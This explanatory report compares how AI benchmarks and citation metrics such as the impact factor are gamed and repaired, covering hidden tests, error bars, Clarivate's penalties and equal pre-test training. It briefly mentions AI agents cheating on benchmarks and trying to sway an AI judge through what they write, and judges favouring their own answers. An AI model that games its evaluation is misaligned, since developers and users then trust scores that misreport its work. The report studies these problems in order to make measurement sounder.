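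Marking software can also be wrong when nobody exploits it. On 12 October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced a new way to score how reliably agents use a computer's command line. The old rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed some real errors. Arena replaced them with an AI judge that considers the purpose of each command. The judge is probably more accurate, but agents can try to influence it through what they write, a type of flaw that Wang and colleagues looked for.

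The closest counterpart in research metrics is the invented author on Google Scholar. Google Scholar counted his false citations, much as a weak benchmark accepts results that the agent can write itself. Coerced citation and citation stacking are less similar because they need other people's cooperation. But the researchers who invented the author planned the deception, whereas a developer may learn only afterwards that its agent has cheated.

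### Prompts, tools and attempts

Two developers can honestly report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark if they tested it under different conditions. An agent's score depends on its instructions, the tools it can use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) write in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the field lacks shared infrastructure for evaluating agents.

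The number of attempts can matter more than the model. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent. If it gets five attempts per task and any success counts, its expected score is

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.92$$

An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task would score about 92% if it had five independent attempts per task and one success were enough, with no change in the model. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. If the agent always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the others, five attempts still give 40%. Evaluators therefore have to measure the benefit of extra attempts for each agent, and readers cannot correct a published score with a formula.

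Allowing extra attempts does not always inflate a score. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can let an agent try five times and keep the answer that works, so 92% would fairly describe what that programmer can expect. It would mislead a user who gets one answer and cannot check it. Similarly, a score achieved with a larger computing budget may be accurate for a customer who can afford hours of computation on each task but much too high for one who cannot.

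System prompts raise a similar problem. Arena's current rules let the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the text that the model receives before the visitor's request. A developer could use this to make replies friendlier or longer without retraining the model. That isn't improper if ordinary users get the same prompt, but a company that connects the model to its own software will usually write a different one.

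Conditions can also change between one model's test and another's. Singh and colleagues found that the share of requests in Russian on Chatbot Arena rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model removed early keeps a rating based on an easier or harder mix of requests than later models faced. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% on another. When the researchers shifted the mix towards the second type, retiring D halfway through produced a different final ranking from keeping it in.

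The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped receiving votes by April 2025, while the site listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which helps readers identify old ratings but does not make them comparable with new ones.

The closest parallel among citation practices is the choice of database. A researcher's h-index can be much higher in Google Scholar than in Web of Science, even though both are correct for what each database contains. A committee can compare candidates on the same basis by looking them all up in one database. To compare AI agents on the same basis, an evaluator has to run every model again with the same tools and budget. This costs far more than a search, and a developer can still object that the common set-up does not suit its model.

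## Repairing the measure with penalties, hidden tests and fuller reporting

DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and CoARA were mostly attempts to change how committees use metrics. The organisations that produce the numbers can also make them harder to inflate. Clarivate withholds impact factors from journals whose citations look abnormal. AI evaluators hide their questions, replace them, or publish more about how they ran a test. The sources on Clarivate's penalties do not discuss AI, so the comparisons between the two fields are inferences.

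### How Clarivate detects abnormal citations

Clarivate's main penalty is suppression. A suppressed journal receives no impact factor in that year's Journal Citation Reports, but it stays in the Web of Science and can qualify again the following year.

To detect excessive self-citation, Clarivate calculates the share of a journal's impact factor numerator that comes from the journal's own citations. It also compares each journal's rank in its field with and without self-citations. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals that lost their impact factors for self-citation, which supplied between 49% and 92% of their numerators. Self-citations supplied 64% of the numerator for the Jordan Journal of Mechanical and Industrial Engineering and shifted its rank in mechanical engineering by 43%.

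Clarivate looks for citation stacking by examining pairs of journals, a donor that gives citations and a recipient that gains from them. One donor, Applied Organometallic Chemistry, supplied 17% of the citations counted in the impact factor of Chemical Methodologies. The timing also looked odd, because 87% of the donor's citations to that journal went to papers from the two years that count towards the impact factor. Clarivate suppressed both journals. The recipient's publisher told Retraction Watch (2025) that the two journals' research genuinely overlapped, and Wiley, which publishes the donor, said its own investigation had found no integrity issues.

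The number of suppressions has varied widely, according to that article and an earlier one by Retraction Watch (2024):

| Release | Journals suppressed |
|---|---:|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20 |

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026), which announces the latest release, reports 22,643 journals with metrics but does not give the number of suppressions.

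The rise from 4 to 20 does not mean that gaming increased fivefold. A Clarivate spokesperson attributed part of the jump in 2024 to the addition of about 7,200 journals. The share of journals suppressed fell from slightly under 0.3% in 2020 (33 of just over 12,000) to about 0.1% in 2025 (20 of roughly 22,000). Clarivate also changes its method. *The positive case for suppression* (Quaderi, 2020) explained that the company had begun comparing each journal with others in its own field, because citation habits differ between subjects.

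Nandita Quaderi, who edits the Web of Science, wrote that Clarivate does not assume any motive, since abnormal citations distort the record whatever the reason. Clarivate therefore does not have to prove intent, but an innocent journal can lose its impact factor. Publishers can appeal, and two succeeded in 2020 by supplying further data.

Climate Change Economics lost its impact factor in 2024 because too many of its citations came from an environmental science journal. Its editor, Robert Mendelsohn, replied that climate economics ought to draw on natural science and that he would not change his policy. Elsevier had a different complaint about Resources Policy, which was penalized for citing two small journals. Those citations greatly raised the small journals' citation counts but made up only 0.6% of the citations Resources Policy gave. A large journal can therefore lose its impact factor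 over a few papers that brought it no benefit.

### Do penalties deter gaming?

A suppressed journal can lose submissions, so editors have a strong reason to avoid suppression. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) introduced an algorithm that looks for groups of journals citing one another far more than their fields and sizes would predict. Among 48,821 journals, it found 184 such groups between 2010 and 2019, including 12 of the 22 groups that had lost their impact factors for stacking. It detected seven of the penalized groups for several years before the penalty, but none once a year had passed since the penalty.

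This is fairly good evidence that suppression stops stacking in the suppressed journals. A single extreme year might be followed by a normal one anyway, but several abnormal years in a row are less likely to be chance. However, Kojaku and colleagues did not compare these journals with similar ones that were not suppressed, and their algorithm could miss a group that had switched to a less obvious method.

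The algorithm also flagged 159 groups that had never lost their impact factors. Some of them probably did nothing wrong. In one group of crystallography journals, most of the citations went to a single paper about widely used software, and two of the journals required authors who used the software to cite it. Without those citations, the cited journal's impact factor would have been 22% lower. The rule resembles the one at the surgery journals, but it is easier to justify because authors are crediting software they used.

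A check for one kind of gaming can easily miss another. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (Heneberg, 2016) examined three Romanian physics journals from the same publisher. The impact factor of one of them, Proceedings of the Romanian Academy, Series A, rose from 0.088 in 2009 to 1.658 in 2014. Removing its self-citations lowers the later figure only to 1.429, so a self-citation check would have found little wrong. But in each of the two years that count towards the impact factor, between 49% and 65% of each journal's citations came from the three journals themselves. That share dropped sharply once papers were too old to count.

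It is unclear whether earlier penalties pushed editors towards stacking. The dates would fit, since Quaderi traces suppressions back to 2005 and The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) dates the first identified citation cartel, of four biomedical journals, to 2012. But analysts may have begun looking for cartels later, and Heneberg does not show that the Romanian journals were trying to avoid a self-citation check.

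Gaming can also be spread too widely for a check on pairs of journals to catch. In a preprint reported by Xu Yue (2026) in China Science Daily, Adrian Barnett, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleagues used software to examine 33,159 papers in 20 high-impact cancer journals. The software flagged 4,085 as resembling the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. The flagged papers drew up to twice as many citations as the others, often from one another, and may have raised one journal's two-year citation rate by 10% to 21% a year. Some flagged papers may be genuine, since earlier research had found that the software produces false positives.

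Clarivate's penalty also works only if readers care who calculated the impact factor a journal advertises. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 5 December has a headline about 20,000 journals that advertise dubious "impact factors". The evidence that penalties leave much gaming unaffected is stronger than the evidence that they shift it elsewhere.

### Retracted papers and journals on hold

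In 2025 Clarivate also stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers in the numerator of the impact factor, but it kept the retracted papers in the denominator. Suppose a journal has 100 citable items and 200 citations, and retracts five papers that received 30 of those citations. Its impact factor falls from 2.0 to 1.7. If Clarivate removed the five papers from the denominator too, the impact factor would be 170/95, or about 1.8.

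The effect has been small so far. According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025*, only about 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million citations in the previous year's calculations involved retracted papers. The change affected 1% of journals, and none lost its impact factor because of it. However, it gives publishers a reason not to retract a popular but fraudulent paper, since the journal would lose the paper's citations and its score would fall.

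Clarivate can impose a more severe penalty by putting a journal on hold, which means that the Web of Science stops adding its new papers while editors re-evaluate it against 24 quality criteria. Clarivate's *Why journals are put on hold in Web of Science Core Collection* says that the average hold lasts about six weeks and that around 85% of these journals are eventually delisted. A delisted journal normally has to wait two years before reapplying, but Clarivate may shorten the wait, or keep the journal, if its publisher investigates and corrects the record. Retracting papers can therefore help a journal stay in the index, even though it lowers the journal's impact factor.

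On 19 March 2026, Clarivate put six of the surgery journals founded by Riaz Agha's company on hold. A week earlier, Retraction Watch had reported that a rule requiring authors to cite his guidelines had inflated the flagship journal's impact factor. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because Clarivate cited concerns about the quality of the journals' content and declined to be more specific.

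In April, Retraction Watch reported that Wolters Kluwer, the journals' owner, had dropped the citation requirement that was still in force during the investigation. But authors must still follow guidelines, and some of Agha's guidelines require citations. Lokman Meho, the bibliometrician who helped with the analysis, said the effect on impact factors would not reverse quickly or easily.

Other publishers have responded to holds on a much larger scale. Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from Heliyon, a journal covering most of science, in September 2024. An internal audit led to more than 1,000 retractions, corrections and expressions of concern, and Clarivate lifted the hold on 14 May 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*. Retraction Watch also reported that the journal's output fell from over 17,000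 articles in 2024 to around 3,000 in 2025. Stricter editing may explain part of the drop, and authors who needed an impact factor may have submitted elsewhere.

Clarivate delisted Science of the Total Environment in November 2025, before the journal's clean-up became visible. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal retracts 100+ papers for authorship issues, editor conflicts of interest* (2026) counted 165 retractions in the following year. Publishers evidently take the threat of delisting seriously, but when one journal retracts a paper mill's articles, the mill can send its next batch to another.

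### Hidden, renewed and retired tests

Clarivate has to infer gaming from citations that authors have already made, but an AI evaluator can change the test so that a particular trick stops working.

Hiding the questions is the most direct defence against contamination. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article about Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, reports that Vals.AI wrote private tests for finance and law, and that Scale AI ranks models on private tests of languages, mathematics and coding.

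Hidden tests are hard to keep secret. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it. Developers can also learn from the scores alone. If a developer submits 30 versions to a hidden test and keeps the best one, it benefits from luck, just as a company does when it tests private variants on Chatbot Arena. The evaluator therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as protect the questions.

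Regularly writing new questions makes leaked ones less useful, but scores from different editions may not be comparable. Suppose an older model gets 60% on the spring questions and 66% on the autumn ones. The autumn edition is probably about six points easier, so a new model's 72% in autumn corresponds to roughly 66% in spring. This correction assumes that the autumn questions are easier by the same amount for both models. That assumption is safer if the evaluator reruns several old models and they all gain about the same. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) skipped the correction and combined different editions of LiveCodeBench, a coding test, on the assumption that their difficulty had not changed.

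Eventually a test becomes too easy to be worth renewing. If two models score 97% and 98% on 500 tasks, only five tasks separate them, and a few errors in the answer key could reverse their order. Hugging Face switched its leaderboard to harder tests in June 2024, when progress on the old ones was levelling off. It later archived the leaderboard and says it had evaluated over 11,000 models since 2023.

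Retiring a test removes the reward for gaming it, but also ends a record of progress that researchers may want. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping these tests as basic checks. A new model that fails a school mathematics test probably has a fault, even though passing the test no longer distinguishes one model from others.

### Open data or secret questions

The Leiden Manifesto recommends that evaluators keep their data and methods open and let the people they evaluate check both. A benchmark operator who follows this advice in full gives developers the questions to train on, but if the operator keeps the questions secret, everyone else has to trust that they are sensible and that the marking is correct. Publishing citation data is less of a problem, because an editor cannot raise a journal's impact factor just by reading the data.

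Clarivate faces a milder version of the conflict. Publishers can count the citations themselves and use the counts to contest a suppression. But Kojaku and colleagues note that Clarivate has published only some of its criteria and not its precise algorithm. Publishing the full rules would help an innocent editor check the decision, but it would also let a dishonest one work out how many citations would avoid suppression.

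Benchmark operators can reduce but not remove the conflict. They can publish the marking software, the procedure and a few sample questions, and release the remaining questions when they retire the test. Before testing begins, they can also publish a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. Once the questions are released, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the operator did not change them. The hash does not show whether the questions are good, so the operator still needs outside experts to review them in confidence.

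An operator can also randomly split the questions into a public half and a hidden half. Suppose a model scores 90% on 500 public questions and 78% on 500 hidden ones. The 12-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Developers can inspect and criticise the public half, and readers can treat the gap as a warning that training on those questions has inflated the public score, but only while the other half stays hidden.

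### Error bars and what they miss

Evaluators can also report how precise a score is. If a model passes a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 6,000 tasks.

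The formula understates the margin if the tasks come in groups of near-duplicates. In the extreme case, the 500 tasks form 50 groups of ten, and a model passes or fails each group as a whole. The test then provides only 50 independent results, and the margin grows from 3.5 to about 11 points.

Comparing two models calls for a different calculation. If they took separate tests of 500 tasks and both scored around 80%, the margin for the difference between them is about 5 points. If they took the same test, what matters is how often they disagreed. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only model A passed and $c$ the number that only model B passed. The standard error of A's lead is then

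$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose model A scores 82% on a benchmark and model B scores 80%. If A passed 30 tasks that B failed, and B passed 20 that A failed, the margin of error on A's two-point lead is 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be luck. If those counts were 12 and 2, the margin would be only 1.5 points and the lead would probably be real. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone. They could if the benchmark's publisher listed which tasks each model passed, and leaving out the questions would give developers little to train on.

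Error bars don't show whether answers were marked correctly. Hugging Face's leaderboard included MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult school and university mathematics problems. Models had to state each answer in an exact sentence, and software extracted the answer and compared it with the official solution. The software often rejected correct answers because a model had put them in a box or used another phrase. It also failed to treat 0.333333 as a rounded form of 1/3.

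Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company rescored all 3,751 models with better software. The average score rose by 4.66 percentage points, or 61 more problems per model. By comparison, random error on a test of this length gives a margin of at most 2.7 points. In the worst cases, scores for the Qwen models more than doubled and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models tended to write answers in a form that the old software could not read.

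The top 20 for mathematics changed greatly. On the overall leaderboard, which included five other tests, the top four models kept their places, but some others rose by 200 or more. The rankings changed even though nobody had gamed anything and no model had improved.

The repair depended on the test being open. Users had reported problems with the marking, and Hugging Face had noticed that Qwen's scores were much lower than its developers' own results. If the test had been hidden, the developers could still have complained that the score looked too low, but users could not have compared the answers with the questions. Operators of hidden tests therefore have a strong reason to let an outsider check a sample of the marking.

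### What benchmark papers leave out

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. About half were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition, and only half justified the claim that they measured what they should. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and 38% reused existing benchmarks or exams, which makes contamination more likely.

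The missing definitions are probably the most serious problem. A benchmark of "reasoning" might consist of logic puzzles, legal cases or arithmetic, and a model that leads on one could trail on the others. Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers.

A checklist mainly improves what researchers write down. A designer can define reasoning clearly and still choose poor tasks, and a benchmark with no definition may predict useful work well. Comparing scores between benchmarks is one way to test the tasks themselves. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and each should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

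Even a valid benchmark can mislead if researchers test an old model and draw conclusions about AI in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched a database of academic publications and identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. They then compared the models in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of testing.

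Their main measure was the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on it, the median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the frontier, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap to the frontier was widening by around 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available stated when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the other dates, and where their estimate was too late, they compared a paper with models its authors could not have used. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be unusually careful, so the gap for the rest could be larger. Either way, the typical paper tested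 a model well short of the best available.

Other omissions make the results harder to interpret. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" rather than particular models. Of the papers with full text that tested reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. Small handicaps from such settings can compound. If nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's ability and their effects multiply, the test captures only 63% of it. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that in practice the settings interact and one can compensate for another.

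Unlike contamination, the lag leads readers to underestimate AI, because a doctor who reads a paper about an old, cheap model may conclude that current AI cannot diagnose a disease. But Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot tell how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, and want journal editors to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. Researchers could state the date, exact model and settings at almost no cost. Access to the best models is more expensive, so they also want funders to pay for it. Reporting may be getting worse without such pressure. They cite the 2026 AI Index, which found that developers' average score on a transparency index had fallen from 58 to 40.

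Leaderboards could supply the same information beside each rank. In *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, tairc recommends stating the exact system, the marking method and its version, the uncertainty, the computing resources and the risks that the test did not cover. The marking software's version is easy to omit, but without it a reader of Hugging Face's leaderboard could have mistaken the new scores for evidence of better models.

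### Composite scores and ratings of benchmarks

Composite indexes combine benchmarks to try to offset the faults of each one. Gringras and Salahshoor used one such index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, to check some of their results. The Leiden Manifesto also recommended using several indicators, but a composite reduces them to a single number. A model that scores 90% in coding and 50% in medicine has the same average as one that scores 70% in both, yet a hospital should not treat them as equal.

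Averaging several tests makes a score more precise and dilutes the effect of gaming any one of them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ten tests of 500 tasks each, and a model's true pass rate is 80% on all of them. If the errors are independent, the margin of error falls from 3.5 points on one test to 1.1 on the average. A developer who inflates the score on one test from 80% to 100% raises the index by only 2 points.

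But 2 points is outside the new margin of error, so the false lead now looks statistically reliable. A developer who knows the ingredients and their weights can also concentrate on whichever test is easiest to improve on. Changing the ingredients regularly makes this harder, but it also makes old and new index scores less comparable.

Zhu and colleagues went a step further and rated the benchmarks themselves. Their Benchmark Health Index covers 158 benchmarks that appeared in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The index combines three scores between 0 and 1:

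$$\text{BHI} = 0.3263\,D + 0.3574\,H + 0.3163\,A$$

Here $D$ measures how well a benchmark separates models, $H$ how much room for improvement remains, and $A$ how widely developers report results on it, giving more weight to stronger models. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, came first with 0.685. GSM8K, the school mathematics test that ERNIE had largely memorised, came 140th with 0.220, partly because models had little left to gain on it.

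The index is useful for spotting tests that no longer distinguish between models, but it does not measure construct validity, and a defect can even improve a benchmark's rating. Suppose models average 90% on a test and its designers accidentally replace a quarter of the questions with ones whose official answers are wrong. If the models get all of these marked wrong, their average drops to 67.5%, and the test appears to have more than three times as much room for improvement. Faulty marking can also create large gaps between models' scores, as happened when Hugging Face's software penalised some models for their formatting.

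The adoption score is the part of the rating most likely to become a target. ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, came seventh with 0.559, although only six of the models had reported results on it. If developers adopted it as widely as Humanity's Last Exam and its other two scores stayed the same, its rating would rise to 0.724, putting it first with no change to its questions. Benchmark designers who wanted a high rating would have good reason to court the large AI companies, much as journal editors court citations. A test that developers leave out of their technical reports because their models do badly on it would score zero for adoption, however well it measured what users need.

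## Where capability tests differ from citation counts

A citation is a by-product of other people's research, while a benchmark score comes from an examination that somebody set and can set again. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, Koch and Peterson (2024) group citation with peer review as "organic" evaluation, in which a field slowly works out what it values. They call benchmarking "formal" because it gives an immediate answer in a single number. They compare ways of judging ideas, not journals or job candidates, so this report's conclusions about particular reforms are inferences.

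### Fresh questions for an old test

With many benchmarks, an evaluator can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the scores hold. Citation counts can't be checked this way, because nobody can ask scientists to cite all over again. A committee can look a researcher up in a second database, but it will mostly be recounting the same references.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of the 2010s. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and a program has to name the object in each one. Researchers had tuned their programs against the same test images for almost a decade, so a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the programs had learned the quirks of those images. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs that had been uploaded to Flickr, the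 source of the originals, in a similar period. They hired workers on the same online platform as before to check the labels, and gave them the original instructions.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
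| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's error on the original test, $L_S$, and on the new one, $L_{S'}$, into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the model's error rates on unlimited images like those in the original and new tests. The first bracket measures the effect of tuning to particular test images, the second the effect of the new photographs being harder, and the third the effect of chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way.

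The newest models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than older ones did. If tuning had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their designers had built on years of other people's tuning. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder, and they could almost recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates.

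The models kept their ranking even though their scores fell. The researchers estimated that the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress, and it came from an apparently small change in how people had picked the photographs. A score of 83% had never reliably measured how well a model would classify photographs in general.

The Leiden Manifesto's insistence on expert judgement is less compelling for capability tests. In an image-recognition test, people have to label the photographs, but after that nobody needs a panel to decide which of two programs recognised more of them. People still need to judge whether naming objects in photographs is worth measuring, and adding more photographs to the test wouldn't settle that.

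### Why competition did not ruin the rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, thinks this success should surprise people. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, because a program repeatedly adjusted against the same questions may end up fitted to those questions rather than to the general task. Machine-learning researchers instead put their test sets on the web and ran the popular ones millions of times.

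He argues that model rankings hold up much better than scores. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other image collections. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

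This evidence supports the claim that rankings held, but it does less to explain why. Hardt, who published *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* in October 2026, attributes much of their stability to luck. Still, ImageNet's ranking stayed largely intact through ten years of fierce competition, which counts against a common reading of Goodhart's law, in which competition over a measure is enough to make it worthless.

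In the ImageNot experiment, every model design learned from the same images. Each language model learns from a different collection of text, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student may get a higher mark by cramming harder.

### Giving every model the same training

Hardt's remedy is to let everyone cram. An evaluator gives each model the same extra training on material resembling the test, and only then compares them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 models, using the MMLU knowledge test and the GSM8K mathematics problems. They first estimated how far models trained after November 2023 were ahead of older ones that had used the same amount of computing:

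$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

In this formula, $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the compute used to train it, $r$ the score from guessing, and $c_e$ the point at which models start to do better than guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. After all 56 models had received the same training, it was 0.5 points on both, too small to distinguish from zero.

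The researchers then produced the advantage artificially by giving some of the older models extra training for the tests. Those models outscored copies without it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups received the full training, the gap shrank to 0.6.

Memorised answers probably don't explain the MMLU gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, in which the evaluator checks which ending the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as in MMLU, a large gap appeared. The newer models seem to have become better at taking multiple-choice tests, which is a real skill but perhaps not the one a reader expects a knowledge test to measure.

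Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, their rankings differed considerably between benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that about 76% of model pairs were in the same order on both, ignoring ties. After equal training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. It rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

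The method is expensive, since the study required 1,464 separately trained models, none with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many recent benchmarks come with no training material, and some companies don't easily let outsiders train their models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the companies are at fault for this restriction, which is fair but doesn't help anyone who has to compare those companies' products now.

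The choice of training material can also change the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that the training material supplied with MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, although the test is about general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, the same model can do much better or worse depending on which training set the evaluator picks. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning instead, which rewards a model for its outputs. Its method needs no separate training set.

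Testing models after equal training shows how good they could become with preparation, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one. The ordinary score is more useful to a clinic that will use a model as sold.

Evaluators of researchers can't give two biologists the same supervisor, laboratory and ten years, and then compare their citations. The Leiden Manifesto therefore tells them to correct for differences between fields afterwards, for example with percentiles. An AI evaluator who can train the models has less need of such corrections, because training them under the same conditions removes some of the differences. The manifesto's demand for open data matters more for closed models than it did for ImageNet.

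Hardt describes two other problems that equal training would not solve. One arises when a leaderboard combines many tasks into a single ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the leaderboard averages their ranks. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. They lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where B is still first. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt says that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to such irrelevant changes.

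The other problem is that models are becoming better than the people who mark their answers. Evaluators increasingly use AI models as judges, and these judges tend to favour their own answers. Statistical corrections exist, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than having people mark twice as many answers. Having an answer key is therefore less of an advantage where the key is hard to write.

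### When chasing the score is useful

In 1985 DARPA, the American military research agency, had only a small budget for speech recognition, a field that a senior figure at Bell Labs had compared to turning water into gasoline. According to Koch and Peterson, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a contest. The grant would go to whoever's program correctly transcribed the most words from recordings that were new to it, and all contestants would have to share their methods.

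The first contest, in 1987, matched a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the matter.

A team that worked only to raise its count of correct words would still end up with a program that transcribed speech better, which was what DARPA wanted. The count was crude, as people knew, since it treats a trivial word and a crucial one alike. By contrast, an author who arranges 50 extra citations has the same paper as before. Some people do write a useful review or guideline in the hope of being cited, but the citations themselves don't make it more useful.

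John Jumper shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the prize as the first for benchmark-driven research, which suggests that gains on a benchmark can reflect real progress. The ImageNet replication suggests the same on a smaller scale, because models that did better on the old photographs also did better on photographs their designers had never seen.

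Reformers of research assessment warn against turning a measure into a target. For an AI benchmark, it may be more useful to ask what a developer who hits the target would have built. The warning still applies when gains on the test don't carry over to slightly different work. The altered coding tasks in MaxxBench suggested that this was partly true of two recent Chinese models. The warning also applies when a test ignores speed or price, since a team could then win a transcription contest with a program too slow or expensive for anyone to use.

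### Products and careers

DORA and the Leiden Manifesto are concerned with fairness as well as accuracy, because a misleading number can cost a good scientist a job.

People choosing a coding model don't have to be fair to its developer. A programmer who needs code that passes its tests today can ignore how young the company is, how little computing it could afford, or whether it was pursuing some other mission. A small laboratory may deserve credit for doing well with few resources, and a funder might care about that, but a customer doesn't have to. The Leiden principles about missions and about reading an individual's work therefore matter much less when someone is deciding which product works.

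The principle that those being assessed should be able to check the data applies better to capability tests. A company can lose customers when a marking error halves its score, and the error misleads the customers too. Governments have also begun to rely on benchmarks. In their review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission expect benchmarks to be fundamentally important in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

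Benchmark scores do affect careers indirectly. Koch and Peterson report that beating the best existing score gradually became a near-requirement for publishing at the main machine-learning conferences. A hiring committee that counts such papers is therefore judging a person by a benchmark. DORA's objection applies almost unchanged to that committee, even if it has little relevance to someone choosing software.

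### Tests that wear out

The impact factor has lasted for about five decades, and Clarivate can keep calculating it indefinitely because researchers publish new papers every year and there is no maximum number of citations. Most benchmarks, however, have a maximum score. When the leading models all score close to it, the test no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated.

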